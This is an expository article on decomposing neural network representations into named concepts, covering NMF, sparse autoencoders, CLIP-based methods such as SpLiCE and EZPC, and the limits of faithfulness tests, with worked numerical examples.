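# Decomposing neural representations into concepts named in language

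## Named concepts and the representations they are meant to describe

Concept decomposition is a family of techniques for interpreting neural networks. A neural network computes long lists of unlabeled numbers from its input. The techniques rewrite each list as a combination of parts and tie each part to a word or phrase, such as "whiskers" or "brick exterior". Researchers apply them to image classifiers, models that match pictures with captions, and large language models to find out what information about an input a network encodes and what its answer depends on.

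ResNet-34 is a widely used image classifier. Its encoder turns a photograph of a cat, for example, into a 7 × 7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Averaging over the grid gives a single list of 512 numbers, called the photograph's representation, or activation. The last layer, the classifier head, multiplies this list by a table of weights to get a score for each of 1,000 labels.

No single one of the 512 numbers stands for ears. Early researchers looked for concepts in individual units of a network, but single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) recounts. The field has therefore moved to concept directions. A concept direction is a vector of 512 numbers, like the representation itself, that stands for one concept. The cat's representation might then be roughly 0.8 × "pointy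 ears" + 0.5 × "whiskers" + 0.3 × "green eyes". The multipliers are called coefficients, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary.

The same arithmetic works for text. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a toy example with two numbers per vector: if "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. They also point out that a plain sum ignores word order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, so a complete list of concepts can still omit who is chasing whom.

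### The common factorization

Stack the representations of n inputs as the rows of a matrix A, with d numbers in each row. A decomposition into c concepts looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ ZD

Each row of D (c rows, d columns) is one concept direction. Each row of Z (n rows, c columns) holds the coefficients for one input. Rocchi and colleagues show that many methods fit this form and differ mainly in the constraints they place on Z and D. Clustering assigns each input exactly one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to reconstruct representations, allows only a few non-zero coefficients per input but uses a very large dictionary of concepts. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier that scores named concepts and predicts the label from those scores alone, takes its directions from labelled examples, text or some other prepared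 set.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) is the simplest case to work with. It minimizes the squared error

½ ‖A − ZD‖², subject to Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0,

so that every entry in both factors is zero or positive. Parts can then only add up; no part can cancel another. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, trace the method's appeal to a 1999 paper in which Lee and Seung split photographs of faces into eyes, noses and lips. It suits encoders like ResNet-34's, whose final step replaces negative numbers with zero.

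*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the short history of such methods on image classifiers. In TCAV (2018), a user names each concept in advance, collects labelled pictures of it, and trains a linear classifier to tell their representations from those of random pictures. The classifier's weights give the concept's direction. ACE (2019) removed the need for hand-made collections by clustering image segments. ICE (2021) replaced clustering with NMF, and CRAFT (2023) applied NMF to image crops, split concepts into sub-concepts and ranked them by their effect on the output. These three methods find directions automatically, but someone has to look at the pictures to name the directions.

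### Several dictionaries, one reconstruction

Suppose a network produces only two numbers per image, and represents three images as (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Here are three dictionaries of two directions each, with the coefficients each requires.

| Representation | Directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) | Directions (3, 1) and (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.625 and 0.125 |
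| (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.125 and 0.625 |
| (3, 3) | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, and all entries are non-negative. But the first image contains only one of the two concepts when the directions are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and both concepts with either of the other dictionaries, so we can't use reconstruction error to determine which decomposition is right.

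The factorization can be ambiguous because, for any invertible matrix Q, the product (ZQ⁻¹)(QD) equals ZD. A Q that only reorders or rescales the directions makes no important difference, but the factorization is ambiguous if some other Q also keeps both factors non-negative. Pan and Doshi-Velez give the condition geometrically. The non-negative combinations of a set of directions fill a wedge, which Rocchi and colleagues call the concept cone, and the factorization is ambiguous exactly when the data fit inside more than one such wedge.

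More varied data can remove the ambiguity. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls a factorization identifiable when all solutions agree up to order and scale, and discusses conditions on the data that guarantee this. In the example, adding images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be enough, because no other pair of non-negative directions could produce both. One of these images would show only ears and the other only whiskers. Photographs of cats rarely show either feature alone, and Pan and Doshi-Velez note that it is generally hard to tell which of the known conditions a given data set meets.

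The same problem appears in SAEs trained on language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 directions on one layer of Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap with a smaller model and dictionary. They trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 directions each on GPT-2, and on average a direction had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Removing the directions that almost never recurred barely changed the reconstruction or the model's next-word predictions, even when the researchers removed four of them for every stable direction in the comparison. Taken together, though, the unstable directions of one run covered much the same region of the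 space as those of another. Much like the three dictionaries in the table, the runs used different axes to describe a similar region.

### Where a name can enter

Choosing among the dictionaries requires a criterion besides reconstruction, and words could provide one. They can be introduced at three points, each with a different effect on the ambiguity.

A researcher can use words to set the directions in advance. If (1, 0) is "pointy ears" and (0, 1) is "whiskers", only the coefficients remain to be fitted, and the table's first dictionary gives the only solution. The decomposition can then contain only concepts from the vocabulary, the list of words and phrases the method may use. The network may not represent whiskers along the direction chosen for the word. Checking the reconstruction rules out some bad choices. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (0, 1) could rebuild (2, 1) only with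 a coefficient of −1, which NMF forbids. But every dictionary in the table passes this test, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the words are right.

A method can instead use words to fix the coefficients. Suppose an outside source reports that the first image shows only ears, the second only whiskers, and the third both in equal measure. The coefficients are then (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the only dictionary that fits is (2, 1) and (1, 2). *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition, on this idea. A language anchor is a quantity that a method computes from words and holds fixed while it fits the rest. Errors in the anchor carry over into the result. If the outside source had mistaken fur for whiskers, the fit would have produced a direction for fur and labelled it "whiskers".

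Alternatively, the method fits both matrices first and someone names the directions afterwards, as is usual with SAEs. The fit is then not limited to a fixed vocabulary. But the ambiguity remains, because each word is attached to a direction found in one particular run, and another run might have found a direction that is best described by a different word or by none.

### How CLIP compares an image with a phrase

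This kind of anchor requires a way to turn a phrase into numbers that can be compared with those for an image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, the model usually used for this. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors with the same number of dimensions. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

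To score a phrase, one encodes the image as u and the phrase as v, often inside a template such as "a photo of pointy ears", and computes the cosine similarity

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries. Dividing by the product of their lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between them. For u = (3, 4), the result is 24/25, or 0.96, when v = (4, 3) and 0 when v = (4, −3).

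To choose among several phrases, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a scale factor and applies a softmax, which exponentiates each result and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. With a scale factor of 100, cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 become probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. These probabilities only compare the phrases with each other, so one phrase may get a probability near 1 even if neither describes the picture.

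*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* also describes the text encoder as generating the weights of a linear classifier from a verbal description. In that sense, every phrase vector is a concept direction, but only in CLIP's own space. ResNet-34 has no text encoder, and a CLIP phrase vector has no meaning in its 512-dimensional space. For a network like that, CLIP can supply coefficients by scoring how well each phrase matches each part of a picture, but the directions must be fitted. Even within CLIP, phrase vectors match image vectors imperfectly because the two occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap.

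### Faithfulness, insertion and deletion

A good reconstruction does not guarantee a good explanation of the output, because the classifier head may put large weights on the numbers that the reconstruction gets slightly wrong. Bhusal and colleagues took images that ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced their representations with CRAFT's reconstructions. Accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. Their method, FACE, adds a penalty to the NMF objective for divergence between the head's predictions before and after reconstruction.

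Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determines the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define it formally using a surrogate, a rule that computes an output from the explanation alone. They add up the discrepancy between the surrogate's output and the model's over all inputs. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) instead measures how much the output changes when one perturbs the concept in the representation. It treats readability, how well people can understand the concept, as a separate quality.

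In image work the common tests are concept deletion and concept insertion. Both start from a ranking of the r concepts by importance. For deletion, the tester sets the coefficients of the top k concepts to zero, multiplies by the dictionary to get altered representations, runs the head on them and records the accuracy aₖ. The score averages the losses:

deletion = (1 / (r + 1)) × Σ (a₀ − aₖ), for k from 1 to r.

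With four concepts and accuracies that fall from 1.0 to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, the deletion score is (0.6 + 0.9 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.70. For insertion, the tester instead starts with all coefficients at zero, restores them in order of importance and takes the area under the accuracy curve, divided by r. Akash and colleagues treat insertion as a test of whether the top concepts are sufficient for the decision, and deletion as a test of whether they are necessary.

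These formulas have maximum values below 1. With 25 concepts, the usual number, deletion cannot exceed 25/26, about 0.96, and insertion cannot exceed 0.98 if the empty representation yields no correct answers. Methods that score close to these maximums are almost impossible to tell apart by their scores.

On ten ImageNet classes with ResNet-34, Bhusal and colleagues found that the ranking by reconstruction error and the ranking by deletion were exact opposites:

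| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.891 |

Kumar and Ahuja distrust deletion tests because setting a coefficient to zero may fail to remove the concept or may damage others. It may also produce a representation that no real image would, and networks can behave erratically on such inputs. They propose a simple linear surrogate instead and check it by replacing concepts with random ones, which should lower the score. They report that earlier surrogate measures fail this check. Their objections are a good reason to treat a high deletion score as evidence that the head responds to a direction, not as a measure of how much the network ordinarily depends on it.

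The formulas for both scores use coefficients, directions and accuracies but not the concepts' names, so swapping the labels "whiskers" and "pointy ears" after the fit would change neither score. Insertion and deletion can show that a direction matters to the output, but showing that it has the right name requires separate evidence.

### Present, readable, used

A concept is present in a representation if the representation carries information about it in any form. It is readable if some definite rule, called a readout, recovers it. The standard readout is a probe, a small model trained on frozen representations to predict the concept. The network uses the concept if changing it in the representation changes the output.

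A probe's success depends partly on how flexible the probe is. A linear probe can miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a very flexible probe may score well by exploiting noise in representations that lack the information.

Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention. In a 2021 study summarized in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a language model's representations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how important the property was to the task.

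Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes can read from a network and what affects its answer. They trained a vision transformer, which keeps one vector per image patch plus a summary vector for its final answer, to count black shapes on a grid. Then they copied single vectors from a run on one image into a run on another. In the last layers, probes read the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet copying that patch's vector did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but copying one from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The evidence comes from one small network and artificial images, and with three or four objects, copying often shifted the count without fully restoring it. The results still show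 that a probe's accuracy can't stand in for evidence that the network uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split among SAE features. Many that contribute to a probe's predictions have little influence on the model's behaviour, while a smaller shared set affects both.

A coefficient in Z is a readout produced by a rule. A large coefficient for "whiskers" means that the rule detected something along the whiskers direction. A small one is harder to interpret, because the encoder may represent the concept in a form the rule doesn't detect.

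### Frozen models and anchored training

NMF, TCAV and Language-Anchored Decomposition all work on a frozen encoder, meaning that they leave its weights unchanged. Their results therefore apply to the deployed model itself, but the researcher has to accept however its training arranged the concepts. The alternative is to arrange the concepts during training.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, show the idea at toy scale. Their network is an autoencoder that compresses a colour into a unit vector of four or five numbers and rebuilds the colour from it. Before training, they reserve the direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0) for red. For each training example labelled "red", the loss includes an extra term 1 − z · v, where z is the example's vector, which pulls z towards v. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples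 (0.09%) had this label. A separate term, applied to all samples, keeps the vectors spread out.

Red can be removed without a search because its location is known in advance. Subtracting the component along v raised the reconstruction error for pure red from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the decoder fell back on middle grey, and left lime and purple intact. Permanently deleting the corresponding weights also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, until the researchers added terms that pushed other colours off the reserved dimension. These figures come from the most selective of the well-performing models among 60 training runs, and the effects of permanent deletion varied considerably from run to run.

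*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes training-time supervision much further by adding concept annotations to language models' training data and routing the models' predictions through the annotated concepts. Fraser and Wielopolski worked only with colours, where both labels and similarity are unambiguous. They expect language to be harder because the similarity of two concepts changes with context and labelling them requires judgement.

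## SpLiCE: writing an image embedding as a sum of word embeddings

CLIP's text encoder places words in the same space as images, so a researcher can fix the whole dictionary before looking at any images. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary of 15,000 words and phrases. SpLiCE writes an image's embedding, the vector that CLIP outputs for it, as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. The method needs no training. It uses one general dictionary for every image and allows only positive coefficients, whereas earlier work decomposed CLIP embeddings over task-specific word lists and allowed negative coefficients.

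### From a picture to a short list of words

The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M, the collection of captioned web images used to train most versions of CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues removed captions with explicit content and ranked the remaining words and two-word phrases by frequency. They pruned near-synonyms until no two entries had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped any phrase whose embedding was that close to the average of its two words' embeddings. They kept the most common remaining entries, 10,000 single words and 5,000 phrases, among them "coffee", "silver" and "birthday party".

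The next step deals with the modality gap. In MSCOCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with human-written captions, the cosine similarity between embeddings averages about 0.3 for two pictures or two captions, but about zero for a picture and a caption. Image and text embeddings therefore occupy two separate cones.

A toy example shows why this blocks the decomposition. Suppose CLIP put a photo of a cat at (0.8, 0.6), a photo of a dog at (0.8, −0.6), the word "cat" at (−0.8, 0.6) and the word "dog" at (−0.8, −0.6). The first number only separates photos from words, and the second separates cats from dogs. No sum of the two words with positive coefficients can equal either photo, because every such sum has a negative first number. Subtracting the photos' mean, (0.8, 0), from the photos and the words' mean, (−0.8, 0), from the words moves both cat vectors to (0, 0.6) and both dog vectors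 to (0, −0.6).

SpLiCE makes the same correction to real embeddings. With u for the picture's embedding and vⱼ for the embedding of word j,

a = (u − μ_img) / ‖u − μ_img‖,  dⱼ = (vⱼ − μ_word) / ‖vⱼ − μ_word‖,

where μ_img is the mean embedding of MSCOCO's training images and μ_word the mean over the vocabulary. The vectors dⱼ form the rows of the dictionary D, so only the picture's coefficients w remain to be found.

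Ideally one would look for the fewest words whose sum points in nearly the same direction as a. Searching through all combinations of 15,000 words is impractical, so Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier problem, which statisticians call the lasso:

minimize ‖wD − a‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, subject to w ≥ 0.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant, makes most of the coefficients exactly zero. Setting λ to between 0.2 and 0.3 usually leaves 5 to 20 words with nonzero coefficients. Normalizing wD to length 1, adding μ_img and normalizing again returns it to CLIP's own space. The result can replace the original embedding in any task that uses CLIP.

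Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative coefficients because few words have a meaningful negative; "tiger", for example, has no opposite. Even when a word has an antonym, CLIP does not embed the two in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after, whereas opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. Allowing negative coefficients improved the reconstruction slightly, but the extra words often named things that were not in the picture.

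### How "lemon" replaces "yellow" and "fruit"

Take a two-dimensional space in which "yellow" is (1, 0), "fruit" is (0, 1) and "lemon" is (0.707, 0.707), and a picture whose centred embedding is also (0.707, 0.707). Two decompositions rebuild the picture exactly: 1 × "lemon", and 0.707 × "yellow" + 0.707 × "fruit". The coefficients add up to 1 in the first and 1.414 in the second, so the sparsity penalty picks "lemon" and leaves "yellow" and "fruit" at zero. Delete "lemon" from the vocabulary and the answer becomes "yellow" plus "fruit", with the same reconstruction. (This arithmetic ignores shrinkage: the lasso also pulls each coefficient somewhat below the value that would rebuild the picture exactly.)

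The picture's embedding stayed the same, including whatever CLIP encodes about its colour. A zero coefficient for "yellow" is therefore poor evidence that CLIP failed to encode yellow. Setting that coefficient to zero also can't remove yellow from the embedding, because it is already zero.

The lemon example comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who found that nouns dominate SpLiCE's output on several datasets. They suspect that many nouns already include the meaning of the adjectives that go with them. SpLiCE can also use several terms for a single concept. For ImageNet's "curly-coated retriever", it returns "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together describe the breed well.

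### When such a sum should exist

Bhalla and colleagues list four conditions that would together guarantee a sparse decomposition. They model each image or text as generated from a few semantic concepts, in varying amounts, and from non-semantic factors such as lighting, camera orientation or choice of synonym.

1. Each picture or text involves only a few of the possible concepts.
2. CLIP's embeddings depend on the concepts and are unaffected by the non-semantic factors.
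3. The embeddings are linear in the concepts, so doubling a concept doubles its contribution and contributions add up.
4. The image encoder and the text encoder give the same vector for the same concepts.

In the proof, the second and third conditions imply that a picture's embedding is a sum of its concepts' image vectors, each weighted by the amount of that concept in the picture. The fourth allows each image vector to be replaced by the matching text vector, and the first keeps the sum short. The proof also uses a fifth assumption, that a concept's text vector is the embedding of a word.

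SpLiCE does not claim that the conditions hold exactly. The fourth fails outright, which is why SpLiCE needs centring. The second fails too, because the model behind the proof counts camera and lighting as non-semantic but SpLiCE returns "macro shot" for one close-up and "blackandwhite bw" for a monochrome photograph. The fifth fails for anything without a one- or two-word name, such as the red-breasted merganser, a duck among ImageNet's classes. The paper defends the first as a natural description of ordinary pictures but does not test it.

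They did test the third, linearity. They placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right, embedded the combination, and found the weighted sum of the two separate embeddings that was closest to it. For text, they joined two captions. If embeddings combine linearly, both weights should be about 0.5. The weights were between 0.42 and 0.48 for pictures, and 0.59 and 0.47 for captions.

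The weights fit well, but the weighted sum matches the combined embedding less closely. The best weighted sum had a cosine of about 0.76 with the embedding of the combined picture, and 0.88 for text. Squaring these cosines shows that the two parts explain about 58% and 77% of the combined vector's squared length. The test also used separate pictures side by side, so it does not address the harder question of whether "yellow" and "fruit" add up in the same way when both describe one object.

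### What the reconstruction keeps

The main test is zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class whose name best matches the picture, without training on labelled examples. Bhalla and colleagues replaced CLIP's image embeddings with SpLiCE's reconstructions from 20 to 35 words. Accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.86 on Caltech101 (everyday objects), from 0.67 to 0.66 on SUN397 (scenes) and from 0.92 to 0.83 on VOC 2007, and stayed at 0.96 on STL10. With 512 words per picture, SpLiCE matched or slightly exceeded CLIP on three further datasets. But CLIP's embeddings have only 512 numbers, so 512 words can be fitted to them so freely that the match is little evidence that the words describe the picture.

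SpLiCE did much worse in a later comparison. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) ran its official code with default settings on a CLIP model with a different image encoder, ResNet-50. With SpLiCE, their score, a harmonic mean of accuracy over two groups of classes, fell from 0.530 to 0.300 on ImageNet, from 0.362 to 0.282 on scenes, and from 0.474 to 0.070 on CUB, a set of 200 bird species. The default settings may suit this encoder badly, but we would also expect a large drop on birds if common words are too general to distinguish one warbler from another. The claim that SpLiCE largely keeps CLIP's accuracy therefore holds best for broad categories.

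Bhalla and colleagues compared their word dictionary with 15,000 random directions and found that the words' reconstructions were often no closer to the original embedding, as measured by cosine. Random directions do better on this measure than one might expect, because in 512 dimensions the 20 best of 15,000 each have a cosine of roughly 0.15 with any given target, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.55 with it. However, the words clearly beat the random directions on zero-shot accuracy.

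Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the named parts could control a prediction on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. They set the coefficients of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, then classified each face by gender and by whether the person wore glasses, using both zero-shot classification and a linear probe trained on SpLiCE's decompositions.

| Classifier | Glasses | Gender |
|---|---|---|
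| Zero-shot, original CLIP | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE after the edit | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Probe on SpLiCE | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Probe on SpLiCE after the edit | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The edit had the intended effect and did little damage elsewhere. The zero-shot classifier's accuracy of 0.69 was still above the 0.5 expected by chance, perhaps because other words in the decomposition carried some of the same information, as "lemon" implies "yellow". In a second test, on bird photographs whose backgrounds misled the classifier, removing words such as "bamboo" and "forest" raised a probe's accuracy for water birds on land from 0.48 to 0.60. Both edits change the reconstruction, so they show that a classifier given SpLiCE's output responds to these words. They are weaker evidence about the original embedding, because the reconstruction omits part of it.

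### Is the lost part "non-semantic"?

Bhalla and colleagues say SpLiCE has good accuracy despite poor cosine similarity because CLIP encodes both meaning and non-semantic "noise", and SpLiCE keeps only the meaning. Another possibility is that much of the missing part is meaningful but can't be expressed with a few words from the vocabulary.

Zero-shot accuracy cannot be used to decide between the two. Suppose the lemon example has a third dimension, in which every word in the vocabulary, including every class name, is zero. A picture at (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) then gets the reconstruction (0.707, 0.707, 0). The cosine between them is only 0.707, but the ranking of the classes is unchanged because the class names are all zero in the third dimension. The accuracy would be the same whether that dimension held sensor noise or recorded that the lemon was half peeled.

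Some of the evidence suggests that the loss comes from words missing from the dictionary. When Bhalla and colleagues added ImageNet's class names, accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably, so at least part of the loss there came from the vocabulary, although the test was also easier because the dictionary now contained the answers. Some of what they class as non-semantic in their model can also be named, as "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw" show.

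Other evidence suggests that a longer list of common words would not help much. A vocabulary of 5,000 words gave the same cosine as one of 10,000, and words from MSCOCO's captions did as well as words from LAION's. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* that a decomposition over a predefined vocabulary can have reconstruction errors when the words do not match the concepts that generated the data. Combinations of 15,000 words can reach nearly every point in a 512-dimensional space, so the difficulty is reaching a given point with only 5 to 20 of them.

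Zhao and colleagues also offer a way to tell structure from noise. Pure noise looks the same after a random rotation, whereas concepts make some directions more common than others. In their tests, CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet pictures had strongly preferred directions, and its embeddings of white-noise images had none. They then find the preferred directions from the data, without using words, and report lower reconstruction error than SpLiCE's. This suggests that what words miss is not just noise, although a regular direction can still record something uninteresting, such as image compression.

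In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in location encoders, networks that turn a latitude and longitude into a vector for tasks such as mapping temperature or species. They applied SpLiCE with a vocabulary of 2,000 nouns from captions of satellite images. Averaged over each set of locations, the reconstructions used about 8 to 15 words and had cosines of 0.30 to 0.46 with the original embeddings, which corresponds to 9% to 21% of the squared length. For two of the four encoders, a sparse autoencoder with about 20 active directions explained over 90% of the variance. A few directions are therefore enough to rebuild the embeddings, but those directions are not the embeddings of common nouns.

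Some of the words were still informative. For Siberia, GeoCLIP's top words included "tundra", alongside words unrelated to geography. GeoCLIP was the only one of the four encoders that came with a matching text encoder. Betti and colleagues had to train one for the other three, and a poor match between text and locations would also lower the cosines.

Given these results, "non-semantic" is too strong a description of what SpLiCE loses, because some of the loss can be named and much of it is regular. SpLiCE may also miss a concept that has a suitable word, if the word's text embedding points in a different direction from the one the image encoder uses for that concept.

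### The modality gap after centring

Bhalla and colleagues checked their centring in two ways. First, they found that the average cosine after centring was zero within pictures, within captions and between the two. Arithmetic almost guarantees this, because dot products between vectors with zero mean average to zero, whatever shape the two groups have. Second, they decomposed the image mean and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "closeup". They concluded that centring removes information about the medium but no content that distinguishes pictures. That is plausible for "flickr" but less so for "closeup", because only some photographs are closeups.

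Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined the gap in six CLIP-type models in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*. They trained sparse autoencoders on a million embeddings, with a small extra term that rewards a direction for responding about equally to a picture and its caption. Most of the learned directions responded to both pictures and text, and these accounted for the models' ability to match pictures with text. The rest responded to only one medium, for instance to badly cropped pictures or patterns of names in text. A few of these were very strong, acted almost like constants and produced much of the gap.

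This explains why subtracting a mean is not enough. A constant shift can cancel what all pictures share, but cropping varies from one picture to the next. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that moving the two means together left the distributions clearly apart and lowered performance, whereas deleting the single-medium directions merged the distributions. The paper describes the deletion as harmless to performance. Its measure of lost retrieval accuracy was about 0.02 or less for five of the models, but 0.125 for the smaller of the two original CLIP models. These figures were also measured on the autoencoders' reconstructions, which miss about 12% to 25% of the variance in the embeddings.

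Their mathematical argument also helps explain SpLiCE's results. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its medium, and the picture-specific parts are at right angles to every text embedding. Then the picture-specific part adds nothing to the dot product of a picture and a caption, so a reconstruction that loses only that part ranks captions and class names exactly as before. This supports Bhalla and colleagues' view that much of what SpLiCE drops is irrelevant to matching pictures with text. The dropped part may still carry meaning, and an image-only task, such as finding similar photographs, could well depend on it.

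The effect of centring varies by dataset. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that, with prompts suited to the dataset, centring both image and text embeddings changed CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by amounts ranging from a loss of 4.2 percentage points on pictures of flowers to a gain of 4.1 on satellite images. The paper recommends centring as a diagnostic tool, not as an improvement.

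### Encoders trained without text

SpLiCE needs a text encoder that shares a space with the image encoder, and most image classifiers have none. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, had already found a way around this before SpLiCE appeared. Their method, text-to-concept, passes ImageNet's training pictures through both the classifier's encoder f and CLIP's image encoder g, and fits a linear map with an offset from one to the other:

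minimize the average of ‖Wf(x) + b − g(x)‖² over the pictures x.

Fitting W and b uses no text. Once Wf(x) + b lies near CLIP's image embedding, one can compare it with the embedding of any phrase without further training. The map is deliberately simple because a more flexible one might compute concepts that the original encoder had not made easily available.

In many pairings of models, the maps explained more than 60% of the variance of the target embeddings. Moayeri and colleagues used the maps with CLIP's text encoder to sort pictures into 17 broad categories, and encoders trained on ImageNet without labels reached 85% accuracy. Most encoders beat CLIP at naming colours. They did little better than chance at reading digits, presumably because training on ImageNet does little to teach an encoder to distinguish them.

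Moayeri and colleagues also built a concept bottleneck model from a ResNet-50 classifier, scoring 28 attributes by text and predicting one of ten labels from those scores. It was right 93.8% of the time, close to the 94.5% that a linear classifier achieves with the attributes that people had recorded. As detectors of individual attributes the scores were decent but imperfect, with an average AUROC of 0.8. (AUROC is the probability that a picture with the attribute scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.)

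Text-to-concept makes concepts readable, in the previous section's sense, but does not test whether the classifier uses them. In an example from *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026), a classifier labelled a photograph "cat", and text-to-concept returned "cushions", which were prominent in the picture but had little to do with the label. The paper's own method, which isolates the features that matter to the decision before translating them, returned "whisker spots". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses linear maps of this kind. It learns one from the classifier's space into CLIP's and another back, so that it can find a concept in CLIP's space and map it to the classifier's.

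### Learning the projection from a start in words

Word embeddings may not point in exactly the directions the image encoder uses for the same concepts, so Ozdemir and colleagues' method, EZPC, starts from them and adjusts them in training. It stacks the text embeddings of several thousand phrases, such as "has feathers", as the columns of a matrix Φ, and initializes a projection matrix A to Φ. For a picture with embedding v and a class name with embedding t, the concept scores are vA and tA. The class's score is their dot product, which splits exactly into one contribution per concept.

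A is trained with two losses. The matching loss, which is the mean squared difference between A and Φ, keeps each column of A close to its phrase. The reconstruction loss, weighted by a constant λ, penalizes differences between the class probabilities computed from concept scores and CLIP's own.

EZPC recovered most of the accuracy that SpLiCE lost in the same comparison. On the bird species, it scored 0.465, compared with 0.474 for CLIP and 0.070 for SpLiCE. On ImageNet, it scored 0.481, compared with 0.530 for CLIP. It is also fast because it replaces SpLiCE's separate optimization for every picture with a single matrix multiplication.

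EZPC became more accurate as λ increased because training moved the directions in A further from the words that name them. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where CLIP scores 0.693, EZPC scored 0.358 with λ = 0.01, which keeps A very near the text embeddings. It scored 0.682 with λ = 1 and 0.692 with λ = 100, but at λ = 100 unrelated concepts appeared among the top ones for a picture.

Accurate predictions don't ensure that each column of A matches a single phrase, because the class score, vAAᵀtᵀ, depends on A only through AAᵀ. If A is replaced with AR, where R is any rotation of the concept scores, AAᵀ and every prediction stay the same, but each column now mixes many phrases. This is the ambiguity of matrix factorization again, and only the matching loss removes it. Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction because the contributions add up to the score, but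 they would also add up after any such rotation.

The names therefore need to be checked separately, which Ozdemir and colleagues did on a small scale. In pictures of the indigo bunting, a blue bird, the strongest response to "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird 96.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". Other examples were less reassuring. The top concepts for the cardinal included "a red head" but also "a pack of dholes" (dholes are wild dogs). Those for pictures of the sea included a hammock, though none was visible, because a concept can score highly through its association with the class name.

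*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the dictionary in a more limited way. Its method, GRACE, scores each word by its cosine similarity with the image embedding, passes the scores through a learned filter that suppresses redundant words, and converts them into positive coefficients that sum to 1. It then applies one learned rotation or reflection to all the word embeddings and uses the coefficients to rebuild the image embedding from them. This can move the word embeddings towards the region where image embeddings lie without changing the angles between words.

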